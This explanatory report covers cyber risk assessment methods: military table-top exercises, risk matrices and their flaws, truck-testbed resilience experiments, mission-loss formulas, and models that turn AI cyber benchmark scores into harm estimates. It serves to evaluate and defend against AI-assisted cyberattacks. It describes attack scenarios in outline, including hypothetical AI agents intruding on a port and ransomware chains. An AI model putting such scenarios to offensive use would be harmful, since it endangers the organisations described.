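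Final planning starts about six months before the test, once the documents have arrived, and the plan should be nearly ready to sign about four months before it. For programs that DOT&E oversees, testers must brief DOT&E on the concept at least 180 days ahead and deliver the final plan 60 days ahead. Funding must arrive 45 days ahead, because most of the red team are contractors and can't travel without it. By comparison, AISI needed four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra once it had built the range.

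The Navy has a faster procedure, the quick reaction assessment, for equipment that the fleet needs urgently. It covers only the questions in the request, and for cyber risks OPTEVFOR suggests a shortened version of the open search for weaknesses. Testers are not allowed to use the assessment to decide whether a system is cyber survivable.

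## The Cyber Table Top: experts judging consequences before a test

The Navy's tests need a working ship and months of planning, so they can reveal a weakness too late for engineers to fix it cheaply. The US defense department therefore also runs what it calls mission-based cyber risk assessments, in which people who design, operate and attack its systems judge in advance what an intrusion would do.

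Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), sets the minimum requirements. Analysts must start from the latest information about the system, its known weaknesses, likely adversaries and at least one mission. They trace the paths an attack could take and rate the risks. The process must include a wargame in which attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers work together. It doesn't replace later operational tests, such as the adversarial assessment.

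The manual's example of a suitable method is the Cyber Table Top, a structured discussion in which nobody touches the real system. The Department of Defense (2018) published the first guide to it. According to its *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*, the department later refined the method with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization. The current guide, from the Department of War (2026), allows for exercises on systems that exist only as designs. Early table tops identified portable USB drives as a threat that the department had not considered.

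### Three teams and a drone mission

Each exercise has three teams:

- The operational team includes the system's users, maintainers and defenders, along with engineers who know its design.
- The opposing team, usually four to eight people, has experience of attacking or testing similar technology.
- The control team organizes the exercise, settles disputes and reports the results.

The Department of War doesn't want the first two teams to compete. Operators should point out opportunities that the attackers have missed, because they know which part of the mission would be easiest to ruin.

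The guide's running example is a drone unit that must watch a hostile training camp for 24 hours in case a wanted leader appears. Only two of the unit's four drones work. They take turns over the camp for up to six hours each, and the flight takes about half an hour each way. Maintenance between flights takes up to five hours, but a drone with a maintenance failure is out of service for 18 hours. The opposing team tries to stop the unit from capturing useful video of the leader.

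The teams also agree on what to leave out. In this example, they assume that satellite communications work and exclude jamming. This keeps the discussion manageable, but the teams can't learn from the exercise how the unit would cope if the satellite link failed.

### Talking through an attack

Preparation typically takes 30 to 60 days, the exercise three to five days, and the analysis another 30 to 60. The opposing team studies the system's documents and prepares attacks that look feasible, but it doesn't have to prove that they work.

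During the exercise, a member of the opposing team describes each attack, when it would happen and what it would do to the system. The operators then discuss how they would respond, what workarounds they have and how long recovery would take. The group spends up to 20 minutes on each attack on average. The Department of War suggests that attackers begin with phrases such as "what if" and leave out most of the technical detail, which many participants wouldn't follow.

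Notetakers record the discussion and can interrupt it to clarify a point. Every attack gets a label such as M2A1V1, which means the first variant of the first attack under the opposing team's second objective.

Analysts usually list ways of gaining access or moving between machines separately from attacks that cause an effect. They rate only the second list for mission impact. Most of the steps in AISI's range The Last Ones would presumably go on the first list.

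### Rating the impact and the likelihood

The control team drafts a scale for mission impact, and the operators revise it before they hear the attacks. This is the Department of War's example, slightly reworded:

| Level | Ability to perform the mission | Delay | Essential function | Critical data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Under 5 minutes | Unaffected | None |
| 2 | Partial to full | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginally affected | Public |
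| 3 | Partial | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partly lost | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 4 | None to partial | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major loss | Sensitive but unclassified, or new technology |
| 5 | None | Over 2.5 hours | Severely affected or lost | Classified |

Each exercise should adapt the columns to its own mission. The drone unit would probably need to add a column for false information, because an attacker who altered the video might ruin the mission without causing a delay or stealing data.

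Suppose the opposing team proposes using a compromised maintenance laptop to give the second drone a false fault while it waits at the base. Both the laptop and the false fault are among the guide's sample ideas, but the ratings are illustrative. If the maintainers treat the fault as real, they lose that drone for 18 hours. The first drone then has to fly home, undergo maintenance and fly back, which could leave the camp unwatched for six hours. The operators would rate that impact 5. If a maintainer recognized the false alarm and the drone left only 40 minutes late, the impact would be 3. The attackers can't tell which outcome is more realistic without asking the maintainers.

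The opposing team's leader rates likelihood, also typically from 1 to 5, by considering how much effort the attack would take and how likely it is to succeed. The Navy's severity ratings include similar questions about difficulty. The likelihood rating doesn't normally cover whether an adversary would want to carry out the attack.

*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) illustrates how to justify a rating with an imaginary system for managing emergency vehicles. Attacks through the vehicles' internal network get a technical rating of 4 because the network can't authenticate messages, but not a 5, because an attacker would need physical access or a more sophisticated remote technique. Attacks through the terminals' USB ports get a 1 because staff have disabled the ports and destroyed them with epoxy. A separate threat rating, which covers the adversary's expertise, is 4 for USB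 devices.

Finally, the analysts combine impact and likelihood in a risk matrix. The Department of War's guide uses one from NIST, with these ratings:

| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 4 | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 3 | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
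| 2 | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| 1 | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

If the false fault has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, the risk is very high. But that likelihood might apply only if the attacker already controls the laptop. If the leader also accounts for the difficulty of gaining access, the likelihood might fall to 2 and the risk to moderate. In the guide's example, attack M2A1V1 would leave the system unable to perform its mission and is likely to work, assuming that the adversary is already on the network. A reader who overlooked that assumption would overestimate the danger.

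### What the testers receive

The analysts produce a table with a row for each attack, covering its method, assumptions, timing, effects, ratings and possible defenses. They also make recommendations, which usually fall into four categories. The Department of War gives these examples for the drone unit:

- **Test** whether a compromised maintenance laptop could alter surveillance data stored on the drone.
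- **Accept** that deceptive emails or websites could trick operators into revealing passwords.
- **Mitigate** false GPS signals with protective measures and backup navigation.
- **Analyze further** whether an attacker could move from the drone's onboard computer to its navigation system.

The teams discuss and rate each effect on its own, but the opposing team's leader also combines separate attacks into short scenarios. A false fault that delays one drone and a false map that misdirects the other might each be tolerable, but together they could leave the camp unwatched.

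The main benefit for testers is a shorter list of things to try, with a reason for each. Manual 5000.103 requires government test teams to plan tests that verify the assessment's results and look for weaknesses it missed.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, even if every rating is correct. One reason is that each level covers a range of values.

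The scales above can produce such a mistake. Assume a likelihood of 4 means a 60% to 80% chance of success, and 5 means anything higher. One attack has a 62% chance of causing a 65-minute delay, so its expected delay is about 40 minutes. Another has a 95% chance of causing a 55-minute delay, so its expected delay is about 52 minutes. But the matrix rates the first attack high and the second moderate.

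This mistake is small because both delays are close to the one-hour boundary. Cox showed that mistakes can be much worse when more harmful events are less likely. Suppose a matrix rates a risk low if its probability and severity are both below half, and medium if only one of them is. An attack with a 35% chance of destroying 40% of a mission's value has an expected loss of 14% and is rated low. An attack with a 10% chance of destroying 65% has an expected loss of only 6.5% but is rated medium. If probability and severity always add up to 75%, as they do here, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so choosing at random would be better than using the matrix.

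Cyber risks may well follow a similar pattern, since organizations tend to protect their most important systems best. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and clearly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. In many of the other pairs, both risks get the same rating.

Expected loss isn't always the right standard, however. If the drone mission fails completely after 2.5 hours without video, a boundary at 2.5 hours marks a real change in the outcome. The likelihood score is harder to defend, because it combines effort with the chance of success. An attack that takes little effort but seldom works could get the same score as one that takes a lot of effort and usually works.

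Some defense analysts would instead estimate the chance of success for each step of an attack, using data where they have it. If an attack has three steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 51% of the time. This method shows how each assumption affects the result, though someone still has to guess the chances that nobody has measured.

I think the matrix is adequate for deciding what to discuss or test first, but too crude for deciding which risks to ignore.

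### How far experts agree

Cox's criticism applies even to perfect ratings, but experts' ratings are also inconsistent. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method for rating software flaws, and found that they disagreed on how to rate some aspects of common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time.

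This evidence applies only indirectly to table tops. The users rated technical severity, whereas a drone maintainer rates consequences for familiar work and can question the attackers first. Discussion may correct misunderstandings, but it can also make people agree for bad reasons. The Department of War lists common problems for organizers, including engineers who insist their design is invulnerable, operators who dismiss the attacks, and a few people who dominate the discussion.

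The department has some good answers to these problems. The impact scale defines its levels, and analysts must use its exact wording. The opposing team's leader must explain a likelihood rating, not just write "easy" or "moderate". Someone who doubts the rating of 1 for the USB ports in Standard's example can inspect the epoxy. The control team must make sure participants hear minority views.

The operational team's leader finalizes the impact scale after the exercise, when everyone has heard the attacks described. The department acknowledges that the longer this takes, the greater the risk of artificially high or low scores. The two team leaders also fill in the ratings before the other analysts review them, so the others may be reluctant to change a number already in the table. If several people rated each attack separately before discussing it, their ratings would show how much they disagreed.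 The office responsible for the system must also agree with the findings before the control team reports them, although it may prefer a reassuring result.

Testing is the best check on the experts' judgments, as the department itself says. In Standard's example, the assessment finds that an attacker could stop a vehicle's terminal from displaying its location, which would have a high impact on managing the fleet. Testers then simulate attacks on the vehicle's internal network and check whether its communications unit switches to a limited mode within five seconds and keeps sending locations. These tests would confirm or correct much of the technical judgment, but measuring how much later an ambulance would reach a patient would require a test with dispatchers and drivers.

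Testing will probably reveal when the experts have rated a harmless attack too high, but it may miss a dangerous attack they rated too low, because testers may never try it. Manual 5000.103 reduces this risk by stating that the assessments should "inform, and not limit, future testing", but testers still have limited time. The guide doesn't report how often tests have confirmed the ratings, which would be the most useful evidence of whether to trust them.

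### Asking operators about an AI intrusion

A table top could also help evaluators estimate what an AI agent's intrusion on a cyber range would mean for a real organization. This is an inference from two uses that the guide describes. The Department of War suggests one-day "mini" table tops to judge the mission risk of weaknesses that testers have already found. It also wants teams to share anonymized attacks and reuse them on systems with similar components, rating the impact and likelihood again each time.

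An evaluator could take the record of a successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range to a hospital that also uses Active Directory. The hospital's engineers would first check whether the agent's route, or a similar one, exists on their network. Doctors, pharmacists and administrators would then discuss what they would lose if an intruder had the same level of control. For example, the pharmacy might be able to work on paper for a day, while the laboratory might have to stop immediately.

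The AI test would replace some of the guesswork, because AISI's figures for the time and cost of each success are a better starting point for rating effort than an expert's impression. AISI's success rates would be less useful, because the hospital has different defenses and people who might notice the intruder.

The participants would also have to imagine what the agent might do next, since the run ended once it had control. They could rate several possibilities separately, such as encrypting files, altering prescriptions or copying patient records.

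Other organizations could discuss the same run. If the hospital rated the impact 5 and a law firm rated it 2, the attacker's skill couldn't explain the difference, because the attack was identical. The difference might come from how much each organization depends on its computers, or from who took part in the discussion. Asking two separate groups at the hospital to rate the run would help to tell these explanations apart.

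## A US Army experiment that measured mission loss under cyberattack

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory also began with a tabletop exercise, about an imaginary heavy vehicle that comes under cyberattack during a mission. The exercise gave them some useful data, but they needed more and better data to measure how much of a mission an attack destroys. So they built a testbed in which a simulated truck drives a route with and without an attack while software records its performance.

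Kott and Linkov (2021) had set out the reasoning in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*. Cyber resilience is a system's ability to resist a cyberattack and recover from it. They compared measuring it to testing metal for fatigue, where engineers bend a sample repeatedly and count the cycles until it breaks. For a computer system, testers would choose a representative mission, apply an attack, vary its strength and record how much of the mission the system completes.

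Kott and Linkov consider red teams very important but don't count their work as measurement. They want experiments that give about the same value each time. This is hard to achieve with a military unit, because its people remember the last attack. Kott and Linkov also expect a stronger attack to lower measured resilience and a stronger defense to raise it. If the results didn't fit this pattern, they would look for an explanation or doubt the method.

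### A simulated truck with real controllers

A modern vehicle contains small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the engine and exchange messages over an internal network. In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) connected real control units from a Toyota security testbed to a truck simulated in Unity, a program for making video games. When the simulation's automated driver presses the accelerator, a message goes to the Toyota hardware, which sends back a throttle setting for the simulated truck's engine. An attack that changes the hardware's response therefore changes how the truck drives.

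A laptop running the Army's network-defense software translates messages between the two. It can also alter, block or insert messages, so the researchers use it for both attacks and defenses.

The course is about 151 kilometers long and includes flat road, flat off-road ground, hills, a long climb and a long descent. The driver aims for 60 kilometers an hour on the flat road and 40 elsewhere.

Ellis and colleagues used a simulation because doing the many runs they needed on real vehicles would have cost too much. A rough model of a generic military truck was enough to develop a measurement method. Experts found the simulated data similar to what real systems would produce, but the team planned to compare the results with those from an actual vehicle.

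### One attack on a cooling fan

In the team's worked example, malware stops the truck's engine fan from switching off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which leaves roughly a quarter less torque for the wheels. The truck keeps going but uses more fuel, so the researchers measured performance by fuel efficiency. Toyota's testbed doesn't include a fan controller, so they used one that existed only in software and simulated the malware's effects on it instead of running real malware.

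The truck's automated defense monitors the coolant temperature. If the temperature stays abnormal for long enough to rule out a brief fluctuation, the defense reinstalls the controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds.

The researchers compared an 800-second run without an attack with two runs in which the malware struck at different times:

| | Early attack | Late attack |
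|---|---|---|
| Malware starts | 283 seconds | 619 seconds |
| Fuel efficiency starts to fall | 307 seconds | 669 seconds |
| Recovery starts, according to the fitted model | 408 seconds | 774 seconds |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the runs differed | 10.76% | 11.42% |

The malware ran for 24 seconds in one case and 50 in the other before it had any visible effect, presumably because a fan that can't switch off does no harm until it would normally have switched off. A tester looking for proof of control would have recorded a success at 283 seconds, when the truck was still driving normally.

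The percentages cover only the period in which the attacked and normal runs differed. Over the full 800 seconds, the losses would be smaller.

Comparing each attack with a normal run on the same ground separates the effect of the attack from that of the terrain. A truck uses more fuel on a hill even if nobody attacks it, and the normal run shows how much. Defense testers often face this kind of variation. A cargo unit, for example, plans fewer loads on some days than on others.

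Fuel efficiency varies so much from moment to moment that the researchers averaged it over 72 seconds, which makes the trend clearer but blurs when the damage started and stopped. They apparently also treated normal performance as the maximum, so moments when the attacked truck did better than normal can't offset moments when it did worse, which could slightly exaggerate the loss.

### Malware and bonware

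Kott and Weisman (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, use the word "bonware" for everything physical or digital that helps a system resist an attack and recover. Software that reinstalls a controller counts, and so would spare engine power. The team models an attack as a contest between malware and bonware:

dF/dt = (F_N − F) × B − F × M

F is the truck's current performance, F_N is its normal performance, and dF/dt is how quickly F is changing. M is the strength of the malware and B is the strength of the bonware. The malware keeps removing a fraction of the remaining performance, while the bonware keeps restoring a fraction of what is missing.

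For the early attack, the researchers estimated M at 0.008 and B at 0.048 per second. At these rates, the malware alone would halve the truck's performance in about 87 seconds, and the bonware alone would halve the remaining shortfall every 14 seconds. The late attack gave almost the same values, 0.008 and 0.046. This suggests the method is repeatable, though the evidence comes from one truck, one type of attack and one defense.

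The fitted values also suggest what the truck's designers should improve, which a total loss figure alone wouldn't show. In the model, the malware acts unopposed for 101 seconds in the early attack before the bonware takes over, and almost three quarters of the total loss occurs in that time. Halving this delay would reduce the loss by about 63%, while doubling the speed of recovery would reduce it by only about 13%. A faster alarm would therefore help much more than a faster repair, provided the alarm didn't cause too many unnecessary reinstallations.

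A companion paper, *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023), develops other versions of the model, including ones with random variation.

### More trucks, loads and attacks

Michael Weisman, Alexander Kott and colleagues used the testbed for a much larger experiment, which they describe in *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023). They combined three truck types, five terrains, four cargo weights and four attack scenarios, with 30 random variations of each combination. A complete set is 7,200 runs of 15 minutes each, or 1,800 hours of driving, which is more repetitions than a ship's crew could manage in an air-defense test.

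The simulated attacks affected the fan, the suspension and the engine controller. The defenses either reinstalled a controller's software or switched to a backup controller.

The researchers concluded that resilience depends on the goal, the attack, the terrain and the cargo, so a truck has no single resilience value. For example, a heavily loaded truck on a long climb needs most of its engine power and would presumably suffer more from a stuck fan than an empty one going downhill. The goal matters because an attack that wastes fuel may hardly delay a delivery. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of very few experimental studies to collect such measurements, here a truck's speed and fuel efficiency.

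The experiment doesn't test how an attacker would get in, because the researchers trigger the malware themselves, which amounts to a white card for access to the truck's controllers. It also leaves out human defenders working remotely. That omission is reasonable for a truck in combat, where, as Kott and Linkov point out, the soldiers are busy and the radio link may fail, but it would be much less reasonable for a hospital or a port.

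### The mission loss formula

The measure behind these experiments applies to any mission with a steady output. Kott and Linkov plot performance over time and divide the area under the curve by what it would have been without an attack. The result is the share of the mission's output that survived. Mission loss, L, is the rest:

L = 1 − (1 / (T × m₀)) × ∫ m(t) dt

Here m(t) is performance at time t, m₀ is normal performance, T is the length of the mission, and the integral covers the whole mission. L is 50% if a factory works at half its normal rate throughout the mission, and 10% if it stops for a tenth of the mission and otherwise works normally. When normal performance varies, testers can replace T × m₀ with the total output of a comparable run without an attack.

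### Two attacks on a port terminal

A hypothetical port terminal normally moves 100 containers an hour, or 2,400 over a 24-hour mission. It must move at least 1,800 for the mission to succeed. Two AI agents attack it on separate days, and testers score each against a 32-step attack path like the one in AISI's The Last Ones.

Agent A completes 30 steps but only slows the terminal to 95 containers an hour for two hours. The terminal loses 10 containers, or 0.4% of its normal output.

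Agent B completes just 12 steps, but they lead to the system that assigns work to the cranes. The terminal moves 20 containers an hour for six hours, 480 fewer than normal, and 60 an hour for the next six, 240 fewer than normal. The shortfall of 720 is 30% of normal output, and the mission fails because the terminal moves only 1,680 containers.

Suppose the terminal had trained its staff to work with paper lists and radios, so they could move 50 containers an hour without the computers. Agent B attacks in the same way. In the first six hours the terminal moves 50 containers an hour instead of 20, so it loses 300 in that period. In the second six hours it still moves 60 an hour, because that is already faster than the manual method.

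| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, with the manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 30 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Containers lost | 10 | 720 | 540 |
| Mission loss | 0.4% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Containers moved | 2,390 | 1,680 | 1,860 |
| Mission | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The step count ranks Agent A far above Agent B, but Agent B does 72 times as much damage. The step count may still reflect skill accurately, since Agent A might have been able to stop every crane if it had tried. But anyone using it to predict which attack would hurt the port more would choose the wrong one.

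Mission loss can mislead in a different way, because it depends on both the attacker and the target. Agent B did nothing different in the last column, yet its attack no longer defeats the mission. If an evaluator tested one model before the port introduced its paper lists and an equally capable model afterward, the second would look less dangerous. For the port's managers, however, the change is the most useful result in the table, because it shows that training staff to move 50 containers an hour by hand would save the mission. Moving 40 an hour would be just enough.

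### When the failed mission has the smaller loss

Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, simulate another mission that depends on its fallback. A military vehicle must keep watch for 45 minutes with its engine off, using a battery to run its sensors, radios and climate control. An attacker makes the battery appear much fuller than it is, so the vehicle runs nonessential equipment for too long. Without a defense, the mission ends after 42.90 minutes.

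The defense detects the false reading within about five seconds and switches off a fixed share of the nonessential load. Wu and Rodriguez varied that share and recorded, among other measures, a loss score for unmet demand for power, in which essential equipment counts ten times as much as the rest:

| Case | Minutes completed | Loss score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.00 | 0.021 |
| Attack, no defense | 42.90 | 0.053 |
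| Attack, defense cuts 20% | 44.54 | 0.022 |
| Attack, defense cuts 40% | 45.00 | 0.023 |
| Attack, defense cuts 80% | 45.00 | 0.045 |
| Attack, defense cuts 100% | 45.00 | 0.056 |

Among the attacked cases, a mission that failed 28 seconds before the end had the lowest loss score, and one that succeeded had the highest. The loss score is high when the defense cuts everything because the crew goes without climate control for most of the mission. Under Kott and Linkov's test, a stronger defense that raises the loss needs an explanation. Here, the loss rises because the score combines crew discomfort and mission failure in one number.

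The model is simple and doesn't represent a particular vehicle, so the exact thresholds matter less than the mismatch between loss and success. Besides the loss score, Wu and Rodriguez report endurance, the share of essential demand the vehicle met, time at unsafe voltage and time to detection. Testers at the port should likewise report whether the terminal moved its 1,800 containers, as well as the percentage it lost.

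### What a loss percentage leaves out

A 30% loss at the port could mean that every crane stood still for just over seven hours, which might ruin refrigerated food, or that the terminal worked at 70 containers an hour all day, which might only annoy the shipping lines. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* acknowledges that cumulative measures don't show how a loss unfolded. Cadet and colleagues make the same point about adding up damage over a whole attack. They suggest measuring it in shorter windows, starting with a tenth of the attack's length, to show when the system recovered.

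The measured loss also depends on the period chosen for the mission. Agent B's original attack reduces the port's output by 30% over a day but only 4.3% over a week. If the attack started six hours before the end of the day, the port would lose 20% of that day's output and the mission would succeed, with the rest of the loss falling on the next day. Testers should choose the period before they see the results.

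The formula also doesn't account for attacks that reverse earlier progress. The Army researchers call this negative functionality and exclude it. At the port, an intruder could make the cranes put containers back on the ship they came from, which would be worse than stopping the cranes.

A thief who copies the terminal's customer records causes no mission loss if the containers keep moving. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, count such thefts by giving weights to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping systems running). They tested automated defenders on two cyber ranges with industrial equipment, one for power distribution and one for a water tank. In one attack, an intruder with a stolen administrator's password tried to copy five financial files. Losing all five reduced the mission score from 1 to 0, although no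 equipment stopped. Even with these weights, somebody has to decide how many lost containers one stolen file is worth.

Hidden access is harder to score because its effect may come months after the test. Boboila and colleagues handle this by scoring the attacker's reach separately, with 1 meaning no access. When an AI defender protected all five files, the mission score stayed at 1.000, which on its own would indicate a complete success for the defense. But the reach score ended at 0.426 because the intruder had already copied the passwords of every account on the network.

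They then multiply the two scores, along with a penalty for disruptive defense, and average the result over time. For this attack the combined score was 0.390. That number is convenient for comparing defenders, but it doesn't show whether the mission suffered or the attacker merely kept a way back in.

The disruption penalty also has a gap, because it applies only to machines where the attacker isn't active. The AI defender saved the files by cutting off a finance workstation. Anyone who needed that workstation would have had to stop work, but this apparently wouldn't have affected the score. DOT&E's approach would count the lost work as a mission effect.

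Protecting workers can even increase the measured mission loss. If an intruder disables the alarm that stops a crane when someone walks beneath it, the terminal may still move 100 containers an hour while its workers are in serious danger. If the managers notice and stop the cranes, the terminal moves fewer containers and the mission loss rises. Testers therefore need to record injuries separately from mission loss, along with dangerous conditions that hurt nobody during the test.

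Many organizations also have no single output to plot. A hospital treats emergencies, performs planned operations and dispenses medicines. Testers would probably have to use expert ratings for some of its work, such as comforting the dying. Ellis and colleagues propose combining outputs by squaring the share of each that survives, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Organizations can give some outputs more weight than others.

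This method can give the worse outcome a higher score. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has two equally weighted tasks, checking prescriptions and handing out medicines. If an attack leaves it able to check every prescription but hand out nothing, it scores 71%. If it can do half of each task, it scores 50%, even though some patients get their medicine. Using the lower of the two completion rates as the score would give 0% and 50%, which fits the pharmacy better. But that rule would also give 0% to a hospital whose outpatient clinic closes for a day while the emergency department works normally, which is far too harsh.

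## Models that turn AI test scores into estimates of harm

A measurement of mission loss applies to one target, such as a truck or a port. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model must consider every target its users might attack, and nobody can test them all. Some researchers therefore start with a task completion score and estimate how much additional harm attackers with that ability would cause.

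*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the basic calculation for one kind of attack:

Added harm = (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attacks, P is the chance that each one succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The first bracket gives the total harm if attackers use AI, and the second gives the total if they don't. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $5 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $12 million, so the added harm is $7 million. The hard part is knowing how much a given test score should change the inputs to this calculation.

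### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has published a detailed attempt to turn AI test scores into estimates of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models of nine attacks. In the simplest, an amateur uses deceptive emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most advanced, a state agency steals missile designs. Those in between include data theft, ransomware and attacks on electricity companies. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

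Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars. They break down the chance of success by steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

Estimated risk rose with 2025 AI models in seven of the nine cases. This is not very surprising, because the researchers chose only attacks they expected AI to help with.

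Each scenario includes the effect on the victim's work. In the attack on a large electricity company, for example, the intruders open circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly a million customers. The risk model includes the chance that this succeeds, but nobody tested whether an AI agent could do it or how long the power would stay off.

### A year of ransomware without AI

The scenario that Murray and colleagues describe most fully is a ransomware attack, in which groups of about ten criminals target firms with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the firm's data and encrypt its files. They then demand payment to unlock the files and keep the data private.

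The estimate for a year without useful AI is:

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million

This amounts to 128 successful attacks a year.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps. For example, Murray and colleagues estimate a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code and a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges. No single step is very unlikely to succeed, but the overall chance is low because an attacker has to complete all nine.

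The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom. The ransom figure is low because only 30% of victims are assumed to pay, at an average of $550,000. The recovery figure comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked organizations to include downtime, staff time and lost opportunities in their estimates. This makes it the part of the risk model closest to mission effect, although it is still a victim's estimate of money lost and doesn't separately record the work that stopped.

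### From a score to an expert's guess

To represent an AI model's ability, Murray and colleagues used BountyBench, whose tasks come from real bug bounties, and Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and asked experts to imagine a model that could complete a particular task and every easier one. The experts then estimated quantities such as how many groups would attack and how often they would succeed.

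Real AI models don't solve tasks in such a neat order. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of, a model found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking from easiest to hardest. They added these positions to get 113, then added up the positions from 1, stopping before the total exceeded 113. They stopped at task 14, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would give 120. They therefore treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them, along with three much harder ones.

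Some of the links between tasks and harm are also weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom. They chose it partly because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might put more pressure on a victim. They acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks fits ransom negotiations well.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts who were approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person.

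They often disagreed about criminals rather than about AI. For example, they disagreed about whether many new ransomware groups would appear, which no benchmark score could settle. Some thought few would, because the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, a large operation, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new groups could work alone with old ransomware code. Some replied that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a well-known name.

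Because the process was so slow, Murray and colleagues used human experts only for this scenario. For all nine scenarios, they also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

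### The estimated loss

A simulation then combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values to get one possible annual loss. It did this 100,000 times for the simulated experts.

The averages in such a simulation can differ a good deal from the most likely values. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If there could be from 1 to 40 ransomware groups, and 10 is the most likely number, the average would be 13.5.

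The table shows the results from the simulated experts. "AI of 2025" means the best benchmark scores at the time, and "top of the benchmarks" means an AI model that can do the hardest tasks the experts considered. For the two AI columns, the simple product is calculated from the published values in the same way as the $102 million.

| | No useful AI | AI of 2025 | Top of the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
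| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success, multiplying the steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Simple product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Simulation, most likely loss | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| Simulation, 5th to 95th percentile | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

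The estimated losses of $102 million without AI and $103 million with it are not directly comparable, because the first is a simple product and the second is the most likely result of a simulation. The simulated figure is lower than the simple product for the same case because most draws include at least one step with a poor chance of success, which lowers the whole result. When simple products are compared, the loss rises about two and a half times with the AI of 2025 and almost sixfold with AI at the top of the benchmarks.

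The range matters more than these central figures. With the AI of 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. A government might reasonably ignore an annual loss of $9 million spread over many countries, but probably not one of $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent fall arose because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average.

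### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Google DeepMind's framework assesses how AI changes attackers' costs but does not go on to estimate harm. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws, which they chose after analyzing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

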